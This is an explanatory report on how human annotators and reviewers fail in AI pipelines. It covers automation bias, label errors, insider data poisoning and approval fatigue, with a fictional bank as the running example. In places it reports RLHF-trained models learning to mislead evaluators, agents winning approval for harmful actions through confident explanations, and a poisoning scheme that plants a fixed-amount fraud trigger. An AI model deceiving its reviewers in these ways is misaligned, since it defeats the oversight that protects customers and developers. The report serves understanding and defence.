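# Human reviewers and annotators as a weak point in AI systems, and what training, audit trails and quality metrics can do

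## Where people label, review and approve in AI systems

People take part in nearly every stage of an AI system's development and use. They write and label the data from which a model learns, compare its answers, check the questions used to test it and, once it is in use, review its output before it takes effect. An annotator labels data or rates model outputs to help train or evaluate a model. A reviewer accepts, corrects or rejects an AI output, another person's label or an action that an AI system proposes. Developers and their customers rely on annotators and reviewers because they do not trust the machine alone, but these people are also a weak point. They misread things, get tired, cut corners, share information they shouldn't and occasionally cheat.

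An imaginary bank can illustrate where people label, review and approve in AI systems. The bank wants an assistant built on a large language model, a system trained on text to produce text. The assistant will first answer customers' questions, later draft replies for the bank's clerks, and eventually issue refunds.

### From the first example to the first refund

The developer starts with a base model, which has learned from internet text to predict what comes next but does not yet behave like an assistant. Annotators then write the answers a good assistant would give. For example, an annotator reads a customer's question about a double charge, along with some instructions, and decides what the ideal reply is. For other parts of the product, annotators label old messages with categories such as "complaint" or "possible fraud". The model learns to imitate these replies and labels.

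*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses InstructGPT as its example of such a pipeline. OpenAI described that model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). In the NIST diagram, the raw internet text is large in quantity and low in quality, while the ideal answers are few and high in quality. Because this small set of examples has to shape how the whole product answers, an annotator who misreads the bank's fee rules probably does more damage here than a web page with the same mistake.

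Next, an annotator sees one customer question with two answers from the model and says which is better. The two answers and the label form a preference pair. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) lists other formats: a yes or no to a single answer, a ranking of several, or a written comment on how the model could improve. Developers commonly ask for answers that are helpful, honest and harmless, but this still leaves a good deal to the annotator's judgment. If a customer asks how to lift a block on a card, for example, the more helpful answer may also be more useful to a thief. Lodoen and Orchard point out that even for a plain summary, one set of criteria may favour brevity and another detail.

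Ordinary users do some of this work too. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two responses and asks which they prefer, and Lodoen and Orchard presume that the choice helps train a future model. These users have had no instructions or screening.

No developer could pay people to compare every answer that training produces. So the developer uses the preference pairs to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a score. In the usual formulation, if answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the probability that a person prefers A is

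1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)).

Training adjusts the scores so that this formula fits the annotators' recorded choices as closely as possible. During the reinforcement learning that follows, the assistant writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The annotators need not see these answers. Their judgement reaches the finished assistant only as the reward model has generalised it, mistakes included. Since 2022, developers have added other training signals, such as automatic checks on code and ratings by other models, but human comparisons remain the standard example.

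The formula also shows why a wrong label can do more harm than a missing one. Suppose the reward model already scores the better answer one point higher, which gives that answer a 73% chance of winning. A correct label on the pair pushes the scores further apart with a strength of 0.27 (1 − 0.73), while a flipped label pushes them together with a strength of 0.73. At that point, it takes nearly three correct labels to offset one flipped label. Real training averages over many thousands of pairs, so a single flipped label usually has little effect. But flipped labels don't average out if they share the same bias, for instance if annotators keep choosing the more confident answer over the correct one.

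Before the bank launches the assistant, someone has to test how well it works, usually with a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with reference answers. A reviewer reads each proposed question and its answer, perhaps beside the page of the fee schedule they came from, and decides whether to include the question. The bank relies on these decisions when it chooses between models, and may also rely on them when it decides whether to launch at all. If 25 of 500 reference answers are wrong, an assistant that answers everything correctly scores 95%, and one that makes the same mistakes as the answer key scores higher. The questions also have to stay secret, because a model trained on them can do well from memory.

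Once the assistant is running, a clerk sees a customer's message with a draft reply under it, or a payment with a fraud score beside it, and decides whether to accept, change or reject the suggestion. In this kind of work, called AI-assisted review, the person sees the system's suggestion before making up their own mind. The clerk's decision determines within minutes whether the customer gets the right answer. Seeing the suggestion first matters because people tend to accept automated suggestions without enough checking, a tendency known as automation bias. If the bank keeps the clerk's corrections for later training, the clerk is also an annotator, perhaps without knowing it.

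In the last step, the assistant becomes an agent, an AI system that acts through software tools. The reviewer now sees a request to refund $400 to a certain account, a short explanation from the agent, and an approval button. A careful clerk can judge a draft reply by reading it, but whether a refund is right may depend on information that isn't on the screen, such as the account's history or an e-mail the agent read ten steps earlier. Once the reviewer approves the refund, it may be impossible to recover the money.

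In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit whose volunteers publish lists of the main security risks in software, published a list for AI agents. The ninth entry in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) is "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", in which an agent's polished and confident explanation leads an operator to approve something harmful. It is hard to tell from the list how often this happens, because it gives a real incident for six of the ten entries but none for this one.

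OWASP's separate list for language-model applications addresses the same weakness by looking at the AI system. Its 2026 edition ranks "excessive agency" third, which roughly means that a system has more power or independence than its task needs. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity calls it the risk on which expert judgement and recorded incidents match most clearly. He advises limiting in advance what an agent can reach if it is fooled. Zenity sells security for agents, so he has a commercial interest in this advice, but the reasoning is sound because a $50 refund cap in the bank's software still works when the agent has fooled the reviewer too.

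### Four ways to fail the system

An annotator can make an honest error, for example by reading a message, applying the rules as they understand them, and labelling a fraud report as a "complaint". The instructions may be partly to blame. Lodoen and Orchard note that unclear instructions lower the quality of feedback and can bias all of it in the same direction. They also cite work by Parmar and colleagues on "instruction bias", in which annotators follow the dataset creator's instructions so closely that the resulting data may make a model look better than it is.

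Skipped work means that someone recorded a decision without really making it. An annotator might pick the left-hand answer every time or ask a chatbot for the label, and a clerk might approve forty refunds in a minute. These people want to get paid or finish the shift, not to harm the model. Many of their labels will be right by luck, so the habit is hard to detect from the labels alone.

Deliberate falsification means that the person knows the right answer and enters another. It is called data poisoning when the aim is to make the trained model misbehave. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a guide to securing the building of AI systems, gives an example in which someone manipulates a model to pass a fraudulent transaction because it is for one specific amount. An annotator who labels payments for the bank could try to bring this about by marking every transfer of that amount as legitimate.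 According to the guide, insiders are well placed to carry out several kinds of poisoning. Falsification can also happen when no model is being trained, for example when a reviewer approves a refund to a friend.

Exposure happens when a reviewer or annotator lets confidential material out by photographing the screen, forwarding a file or talking about an unreleased product, even though the label itself may be perfect. According to OWASP's guide, ordinary software developers can often test with invented data, but a model has to learn from real data, so sensitive records, such as the customer letters the bank's annotators read, end up in the development environment.

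Security specialists distinguish between integrity, meaning that data and systems stay correct and do what their owners intend, and confidentiality, meaning that only the right people can see them. Honest error, skipped work and falsification damage integrity, while exposure damages confidentiality. One act can damage both. An annotator who pastes a customer's letter into a public chatbot to get a label has skipped the work and exposed the letter. A leaked benchmark question is a breach of confidentiality at first, and becomes an integrity problem once it enters a model's training data.

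The official taxonomies cover these failures unevenly. In the March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as an attacker making a system misperform to serve the attacker's ends. They say that poisoning can reach the human-feedback stage, where a developer may deliberately gather data from many people. They exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. They use their field's term "privacy compromise" where older security taxonomies would refer to "confidentiality", and they mostly mean attackers who extract information from a model or the systems around it. An annotator who photographs data with a phone probably falls under conventional security, which they leave to other taxonomies.

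OWASP's guide makes a slightly odd distinction between accidents that affect confidentiality and those that affect integrity. It treats a leak of training or test data as a security issue whether it results from an attack or an unintended failure. It calls false data that enters a training set by accident a real risk, but places it outside security. OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications covers both kinds of harm, with "sensitive information disclosure" second and "data and model poisoning" fifth according to SC World's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, but none of its ten headings mentions careless labelling.

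A bank that took its controls only from these documents would watch for saboteurs and leakers. It could easily miss annotators who misunderstood the rules or never read the message, and they are probably far more common. This division makes sense for a security team, which has to limit its scope. It is less useful for training a model, because the model learns from a wrong label in the same way whatever the reason for it.

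### Counting a reviewer's mistakes

A false approval is a wrong or harmful item that a reviewer lets through, and a false rejection is an item that was fine but that the reviewer stops. The catch rate is the share of wrong or harmful items that the reviewer stops, and the base rate is the share of all items that are wrong or harmful before review.

Suppose the bank's agent proposes 10,000 refunds and 100 of them are fraudulent, a base rate of 1%. The reviewer stops 80 of the fraudulent refunds and mistakenly stops 2% of the 9,900 legitimate ones.

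| | Fraudulent | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Approved | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The reviewer's catch rate is 80%, but only 80 of the 278 rejections (29%) are right, so most of the customers whose refunds the reviewer blocks have done nothing wrong. Overall, the reviewer decides 97.8% of cases correctly. A colleague who approves everything without looking is right in 99% of cases but catches nobody, and would earn more than the reviewer if a manager paid them for accuracy.

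The share of a reviewer's rejections that are correct depends on the base rate of fraud in the queue as well as on the reviewer's skill. In a queue of 10,000 refunds, 1,000 of them fraudulent, a reviewer who rejects 80% of fraudulent refunds and 2% of good ones will stop 800 frauds and 180 good refunds, so 82% of the rejections are right. If only 10 of the 10,000 are fraudulent, the same reviewer will stop 8 frauds and about 200 good refunds, and only 4% of the rejections are right. Two reviewers' rejection records are therefore hard to compare unless their queues have similar base rates.

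A review can be worthwhile even if only a small share of its rejections are correct. If each fraud costs the bank $400 and each wrongly held refund costs $10 in staff time and apologies, the reviewer in the table saves $32,000 at a cost of $1,980, not counting the reviewer's pay. If each fraud cost the bank less, or wrongly held refunds upset customers more, the review could cost more than it saves. Working this out requires both the catch rate and the number of false rejections, which overall accuracy doesn't show.

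All of this assumes that somebody knows which 100 refunds were fraudulent. In a live queue nobody does, and the 20 false approvals look the same as the 9,702 correct ones until a loss is discovered. One partial remedy is for the organiser to test annotators with gold items, which have trusted answers and are mixed unmarked into the work. When two people label the same item differently, adjudication sends it to another person, usually more senior, who decides. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of who decided what, on what information, and what anyone changed later. If an approval turns out to be bad, the bank can use this record to go back to everything else the same person approved.

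## Why reviewers accept wrong AI suggestions

Suppose the bank's clerk opens a fraudulent payment that has a low fraud score, 4 out of 100. The clerk approves it, but without the score might have noticed that the customer's address had changed that morning. Relying too much on the score in this way is called automation bias, and it can affect careful clerks as well as lazy ones. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), aviation researchers described it first, and later studies documented it among doctors who use decision software. Much of the best evidence still comes from medicine, where a biopsy or a few years of follow-up eventually shows whether a decision was right.

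### From suggestion to acceptance

Without a score, a clerk reviewing a payment has to ask what, if anything, is wrong with it. Seeing a low score first makes the clerk more likely to ask instead whether there is any reason to disagree, a narrower question that is easier to answer with a no. The score then acts as an anchor, a starting value from which people adjust too little. A clerk who would have put the chance of fraud at 60% from the payment alone might put it at 25% after seeing a score of 4, and let the payment through.

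Reviewers also start to see checking as wasted effort. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) takes this explanation from survey research, where one person sorts respondents' answers into categories and another checks the result. Checkers save effort by accepting the categories already assigned. They also expect some logic behind those choices, so they easily excuse a random mistake.

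An AI suggestion can make reviewers more confident without making them look again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms (breast X-rays) after seeing an AI system's output. Sometimes they changed their stated confidence but not their classification. The main reason they gave for these changes was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

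A clerk who follows a wrong score can also blame the software, but has to answer for wrongly overruling it. In an article by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), the radiologist Dratsch says automation bias can decrease if users feel accountable for their own decisions. This is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than for anchoring.

### Acting on a false alarm and missing what the AI missed

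A reviewer may act on a wrong suggestion, for example by blocking an honest customer's refund because of a false fraud alert. They may also fail to act on a problem because the system raised no alert and they assumed nothing was wrong. Both errors are automation bias, but a reviewer may avoid one and still make the other.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* shows reviewers acting on an AI's false alarms. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI findings. On some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that wasn't there. The inexperienced readers saw nothing remarkable in 19 of 30 readings of those scans without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and the very experienced ones stayed at 19. With nine readers split into three groups,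 it is hard to say how far experience generally protects people.

Experience protected reviewers less in an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes as the clearest experimental estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

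*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the AI marks nothing. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, they read the same 60 with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious regions. The researchers had deliberately included many cases the system got wrong. It had missed 14 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 healthy cases. It was right on the other 32, finding 26 cancers and leaving 6 healthy cases unmarked.

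| Readers' median result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught, where the AI had missed the cancer | 71% | 39% |
| Healthy cases cleared, where the AI had raised a false alarm | 21% | 39% |

In the first row, the typical reader went from finding about ten of the 14 cancers to finding five or six. The second row is more surprising because readers cleared more healthy cases, whereas simply obeying the AI would have led them to clear fewer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, which reports on the full study in the journal *Radiology*, describes a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers wrongly marked when they read it alone. When the AI put three false prompts on the same image, only two readers wrongly marked it.

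The readers may have treated the AI's marks with suspicion but assumed that unmarked areas were safe. The eye tracking gives this some support, because readers' eyes settled on fewer points per second (0.44 against 0.47) on the cancers that the AI had missed, but that change is small next to the 32-point fall in cancers caught. Alternatively, the readers may have become less willing to raise a concern once they had AI support, whatever it showed. They would then catch fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed and also raise fewer false alarms.

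An earlier experiment, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, fits the second explanation. AI support lowered the share of cancers caught by 7%, raised the share of healthy cases cleared by 28%, and cut the average reading time from 21 seconds to 13. Taib and colleagues' study had only six healthy cases without a mark, too few to distinguish between the two explanations. Under either one, AI help made readers more likely to miss a cancer that the AI had missed.

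The fall is unlikely to be the same size in a clinic, because the AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases and the unaided reading always came first. Hall (2026) adds in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the researchers tested only one vendor's software and that the readers had little experience working with AI. The effect could also be larger in practice, because readers who have watched a system get things right for years may search even less when it marks nothing.

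The same problem would arise at the bank. The filter gives the frauds it misses a low score, so they look just like safe payments to the clerk who is supposed to catch them.

### When correcting the AI takes effort

Unlike radiologists, many annotators are not highly trained. Beck and colleagues studied 2,784 American crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions and had to say whether the figure an AI had supposedly extracted from each table was correct. The researchers had prepared these figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

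They varied three things at random. The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong. Some participants only had to flag an error, while others also had to type in the correct value. Half of the participants were told that the most accurate 10% would earn a £0.75 bonus.

The researchers then scored everyone on the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right.

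Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions made a meaningful difference. The second result is surprising because Dratsch and colleagues had used ten correct suggestions to win their readers' trust. Three tables may be too few to form an impression, or people may already have opinions about AI that three tables can't change.

Participants who had to type the correct value flagged fewer errors and accepted more wrong suggestions, as one would expect of people saving effort. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. That difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. The bank would still be worse off, because it loses far more by approving a fraud than by wrongly holding a refund. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the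 ones it flags, so that nobody can save effort by approving.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those who liked AI accepted more of its errors, while the sceptics were more accurate overall even though they rejected more correct suggestions. This isn't enough evidence to conclude that a bank should hire sceptics. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, and four of the seven suggestions that counted were wrong, which gave an advantage to anyone inclined to reject suggestions. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the same inclination could lower accuracy.

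Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors when spotting them required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. Each percentage rests on very few tables, but the gap is wide, and it suggests that much of what looks like misplaced trust is a lack of knowledge. Beck and colleagues also had no group that worked without suggestions, so their experiment can't show how many of these errors people would have made alone.

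### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

People also defer to other people, so some apparent automation bias may be ordinary deference. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, separated the two by keeping the mistake fixed and changing only its supposed source. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10, and told some that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had. The mark was too harsh in one version of the work, where four of the five answers were right and the fair mark was 8, and too lenient in the other, where only one was right and the fair mark was 2. A list beside the work showed which answers were right, so the teachers could work out the fair mark without specialist knowledge.

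The teachers' own marks were still well off the fair one. In the harsh version, they were off by an average of 1.38 points when the 5 came from a colleague and 1.58 points when it came from the AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. In the lenient version, the average gaps were 1.93 points for the colleague and 1.81 for the AI, a difference that could easily be chance.

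Most of the gap therefore appeared regardless of who had supposedly given the mark. Some of it may come from the teachers' own ideas about marking, which can't be ruled out because every teacher saw a 5 before grading the work. The AI label had an additional effect only when the mark was too strict. If clerks behave like these teachers, automation bias would be a greater risk to customers whom an AI wrongly refuses than to the bank when its AI is too generous.

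Goulas and colleagues think that the teachers let the harsh mark stand because they saw the AI as competent. But the teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. They also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying their choice. The effect appeared among younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers, but the differences between groups are uncertain. The results do not support the idea that people who are comfortable with technology will be better at overseeing it.

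### Labels that a model has filled in first

Many annotation projects save time by having a model fill in the labels for annotators to check and correct, which is usually called pre-annotation. Any model mistake that an annotator doesn't correct becomes part of the data, which biases the labels towards the model's output. If someone then uses those labels to test the model, those mistakes count as correct answers.

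Suppose the bank's assistant sorts 1,000 customer messages and gets 900 right. Annotators check its labels, correct 60 of the 100 mistakes and leave the other 40. The assistant now agrees with 940 of the finished labels, so its measured accuracy is 94% when its true accuracy is 90%. In general, if the true accuracy is *a* and annotators correct a share *c* of the mistakes without spoiling any correct labels, the measured accuracy is

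*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*).

The less the annotators catch, the better the model looks. If they catch nothing, it scores 100%.

A competing model tested on the same labels can lose points for correct answers. Suppose it gets 920 of the messages right, including the 40 on which the annotators accepted the assistant's mistake. Those 40 answers count as wrong, so the better model scores 88% and the bank buys the worse one. If the annotators had labeled the messages without suggestions and made 40 mistakes at random, both models would have lost a few points and the better one would probably still have scored higher.

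Reviewers probably miss some kinds of error more often than others. If annotators catch errors at the rates that Beck and colleagues measured, they would leave 18 of every 100 misspelt or invented figures in the data, but 69 of every 100 errors that require an understanding of the rules. The next model trained on that data would learn the remaining errors, including most of those that require an understanding of the rules, as correct answers.

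In controlled experiments, people have adopted a model's specific errors, although the tasks were simpler than most real annotation. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified images by their proportions of dark and light cells. The AI gave biased advice on one type of image, those with a 40/60 split. Participants who had its help made more errors on those images than participants without it, and almost no errors on the others. Because the task was easy, the extra errors came from the advice.

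A later study of the same kind, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that a warning reduced the effect. Even without a warning, 81.6% of participants said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's results. In one of its experiments, participants who followed the biased advice more also tended to find the AI more helpful, with a correlation of 0.43, where 1 is a perfect match. If a project manager asks annotators whether pre-filled labels help, the most favourable answers may therefore come from those the labels misled most.

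Beck and colleagues say that research on how pre-annotation affects data quality is limited. They also note that studies reporting high quality often measure it by how well annotators agree. This can be misleading because two annotators who accept the same wrong label agree perfectly. A safer check is to have people label a random sample of items without seeing the model's answers and then compare the two sets of labels.

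### Training on approval can make wrong answers more convincing

Reviewers sometimes miss an AI's accidental mistakes, but their weaknesses can also shape the mistakes a model makes when developers train it on human approval. If reviewers can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one that sounds careful and complete, the reward model trained on their judgments will score both highly. Training then makes both more common, and it may be easier for the model to sound careful than to be right. This can happen without any intent to deceive, by the developers or the model.

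In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on question-answering and programming tasks. They found that training with the usual, imperfect reward led the model to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when it was wrong.

They then tested a perfect reward, given only if the answer was correct or the program passed every test. The model's answers became correct more often, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the model had learned to give the right answer without learning to explain it well, and evaluators often said they were unsure. Approval is therefore a poor measure of correctness, since people can accept a wrong answer that is well presented and hesitate over a correct one that is badly explained.

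These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may well be different now. Developers have since added automatic checks on code and mathematics to training, and these work much like Wen and colleagues' perfect reward. But developers can't automatically test whether a reply to an upset customer is fair, so they still depend on human approval for answers like that. Training may also have rewarded agents for the confident explanations that, OWASP warns, can win approval for harmful actions.

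### When AI help raises accuracy, and what to show the reviewer

AI assistance often makes people more accurate on average, which is the main argument for using it despite these problems. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, with and without AI support. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a random cancer case as more suspicious than a random healthy one, rose from 0.93 to 0.97 with AI. The radiologists also caught 87.2% of cancers, up from 81.7%, and cleared 91.1% of healthy cases, up from 89.0%, though either gain could be chance.

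The eye tracking shows that with the AI, the radiologists looked at less of each breast (9.5% of its area, down from 11.1%) and spent longer on the cancers. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which it was on their cases. But searching this way would be expected to hurt readers' performance when the AI misses a cancer. The two mammography studies are compatible because Taib and colleagues deliberately filled much of their test with the AI's mistakes.

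Whether assistance helps overall depends on how often the AI is right and how badly people do when it is wrong. If *p* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, *R* the reviewer's accuracy on those cases and *W* their accuracy on the rest, the reviewer's overall accuracy is

*pR* + (1 − *p*)*W*.

In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced readers were correct 82.3% of the time when the AI was right (*R*) and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong (*W*). If they would have scored 75% alone, the AI would have to be right about 80% of the time for them to do as well with it as without it. This is only a rough guide, because *R* and *W* also change as people learn how far to trust a system.

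AI assistance doesn't always improve people's judgments. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) found that AI-assisted teams were no better than human-only teams at assessing whether social science research could be reproduced. An average gain can also hide losses on the cases that matter most. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a pathology study in which an AI assistant improved overall performance but led readers to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases.

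Reviewers might accept fewer wrong suggestions if they see evidence they can check along with the AI's verdict. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on a simulation in which breast radiologists followed wrong AI advice 36.1% of the time when they saw only the advice, and 17.8% of the time when they also saw a heatmap of the image regions behind it. The study involved only six radiologists, but the improvement makes sense because a heatmap shows them where to look, and they can see for themselves if nothing is there.

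A written explanation is riskier than a heatmap because a good one can convince readers without giving them anything to check. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in which radiologists saw a language model's diagnosis and its reasons. Better reasons made readers less likely to reject a correct diagnosis, but they also multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong one by 1.71. For a reader who would otherwise have a 50% chance of accepting a wrong diagnosis, that increase would raise the chance to 63%.

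For a refund, then, the bank would probably do better to show the clerk the customer's e-mail and the account history than the agent's paragraph justifying the refund. But a heatmap can't highlight a cancer the AI missed, and an agent that missed a suspicious e-mail won't attach it to the request. To catch those errors, the reviewer has to look at the case before seeing the AI's suggestion, which takes up some of the time the AI was meant to save.

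## How long queues and rare errors lower the catch rate

A clerk who looks at each refund before seeing the AI's suggestion can still miss fraud, for two easily confused reasons. People's attention fades the longer they work at the same task, and even when fresh, they miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. A break should help a tired clerk, who misses common errors as well as rare ones, but a clerk who has learned that 99 refunds in 100 are fine will still expect the next one to be fine afterwards.

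### Missing what is seldom there

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images made of overlapping, half-transparent photographs. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30% and were much quicker to decide that an image had no tool. In the bank's queue of 10,000 refunds with 100 frauds, missing 30% instead of 7% would mean 30 false approvals instead of 7.

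Most of the later research suggests that people see rare targets about as well as common ones but want more evidence before they report one. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in people's threshold for reporting a target, but no reliable change in their ability to tell targets from everything else.

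Suppose the clerk's suspicion of each refund is a number. Good refunds average 0, fraudulent ones average 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A clerk who rejects everything above 1 catches 84% of the frauds and wrongly stops 16% of the good refunds. If the clerk raises the threshold to 2, they catch 50% of the frauds and wrongly stop 2% of the good refunds, although every refund looks as suspicious as before.

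A clerk who adjusts the threshold to how rare fraud is, but not to what mistakes cost, will let far too many frauds through. With 1% fraud, the threshold that gives the fewest mistakes is about 3.3, which would be sensible if all mistakes cost the same, but it catches only 10% of the frauds. At the costs assumed earlier ($400 for a missed fraud, $10 for a wrongly held refund), the cheapest threshold is about 1.45, which catches 71%.

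The laboratory figures may overstate the problem. Caruso and colleagues found that smaller studies reported bigger effects, which can mean that researchers left weaker results unpublished. The shift was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms there was nothing to find, so it probably teaches people to expect nothing. Bank clerks rarely get such feedback, so the shift may be smaller for them.

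Some misses are slips. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people get used to answering "nothing there" and respond too fast, and that many of the misses disappear if they can correct themselves. An undo button might therefore help, but it's unlikely to be enough for harder searches. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and others tried, including making people slow down and having two people search together. Only one raised detection: breaking up the long stretches of rare targets with short bursts of frequent ones, with feedback during the bursts. It also produced more false alarms, which would be expected if it lowered people's threshold for reporting a target.

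Professionals miss rare targets too. In *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how far the threshold moved.

A queue's overall error rate can also hide much rarer kinds of error. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on data from a smartphone game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A clerk at the bank may be good at spotting stolen cards, which come up every week, but still miss a type of fraud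 that comes up twice a year.

### Attention over a long session

Tiredness and rarity are not entirely separate, because rare targets also make the work dull. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search 1,420 displays each for a letter T among Ls. The T was there 10% of the time for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses in the group with rare targets. This finding relies on people's own reports, and the researchers couldn't control whose mind wandered, so it doesn't rule out a shifted threshold. If it is right, boredom explains some of the misses that seem to be due to rarity.

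The evidence on how quickly reviewers' attention fades is weaker. Psychologists have studied vigilance for decades, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the classic experiments used signals that appeared only briefly. A mammogram or a refund request, however, stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on, so someone whose attention lapses for ten seconds can still go back and read it.

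When people who have to approve an AI agent's actions one after another stop paying attention to what they approve, it is usually called approval fatigue. Much of the evidence comes from coding agents, which write programs and run commands on a developer's computer. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Code, has a manual mode in which it asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%.

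A 97% approval rate doesn't show that reviewers are careless. If 99% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission requests. This suggests that they read plans more closely, but they can also reject a plan because they would have done it differently, and they have fewer such reasons to reject a routine command.

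A survey of 203 users of coding agents gives better evidence that people take permission prompts less seriously than other kinds of review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 61% of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than the others, so awareness of the risk doesn't seem to be enough. However, these developers may simply have used agents more.

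Reviewers can approve too much for reasons other than fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may come from habit or pressure to deliver, so agent developers shouldn't read it as growing trust. Approval prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that user review contributed to the trouble in 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, which even a well-rested user can't judge from a script's name.

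### One dangerous command among the safe ones

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that measured the catch rate directly. It had built auto mode, an alternative to permission prompts in which a classifier model checks the agent's proposed actions and allows or blocks them. Anthropic wanted to know whether this was at least as safe as a person clicking through prompts.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. At some point in each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which did not run even if approved.

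The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Fatigue would explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but each harmless prompt also taught testers to expect more harmless ones. The experiment can't separate these two effects. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier to begin with.

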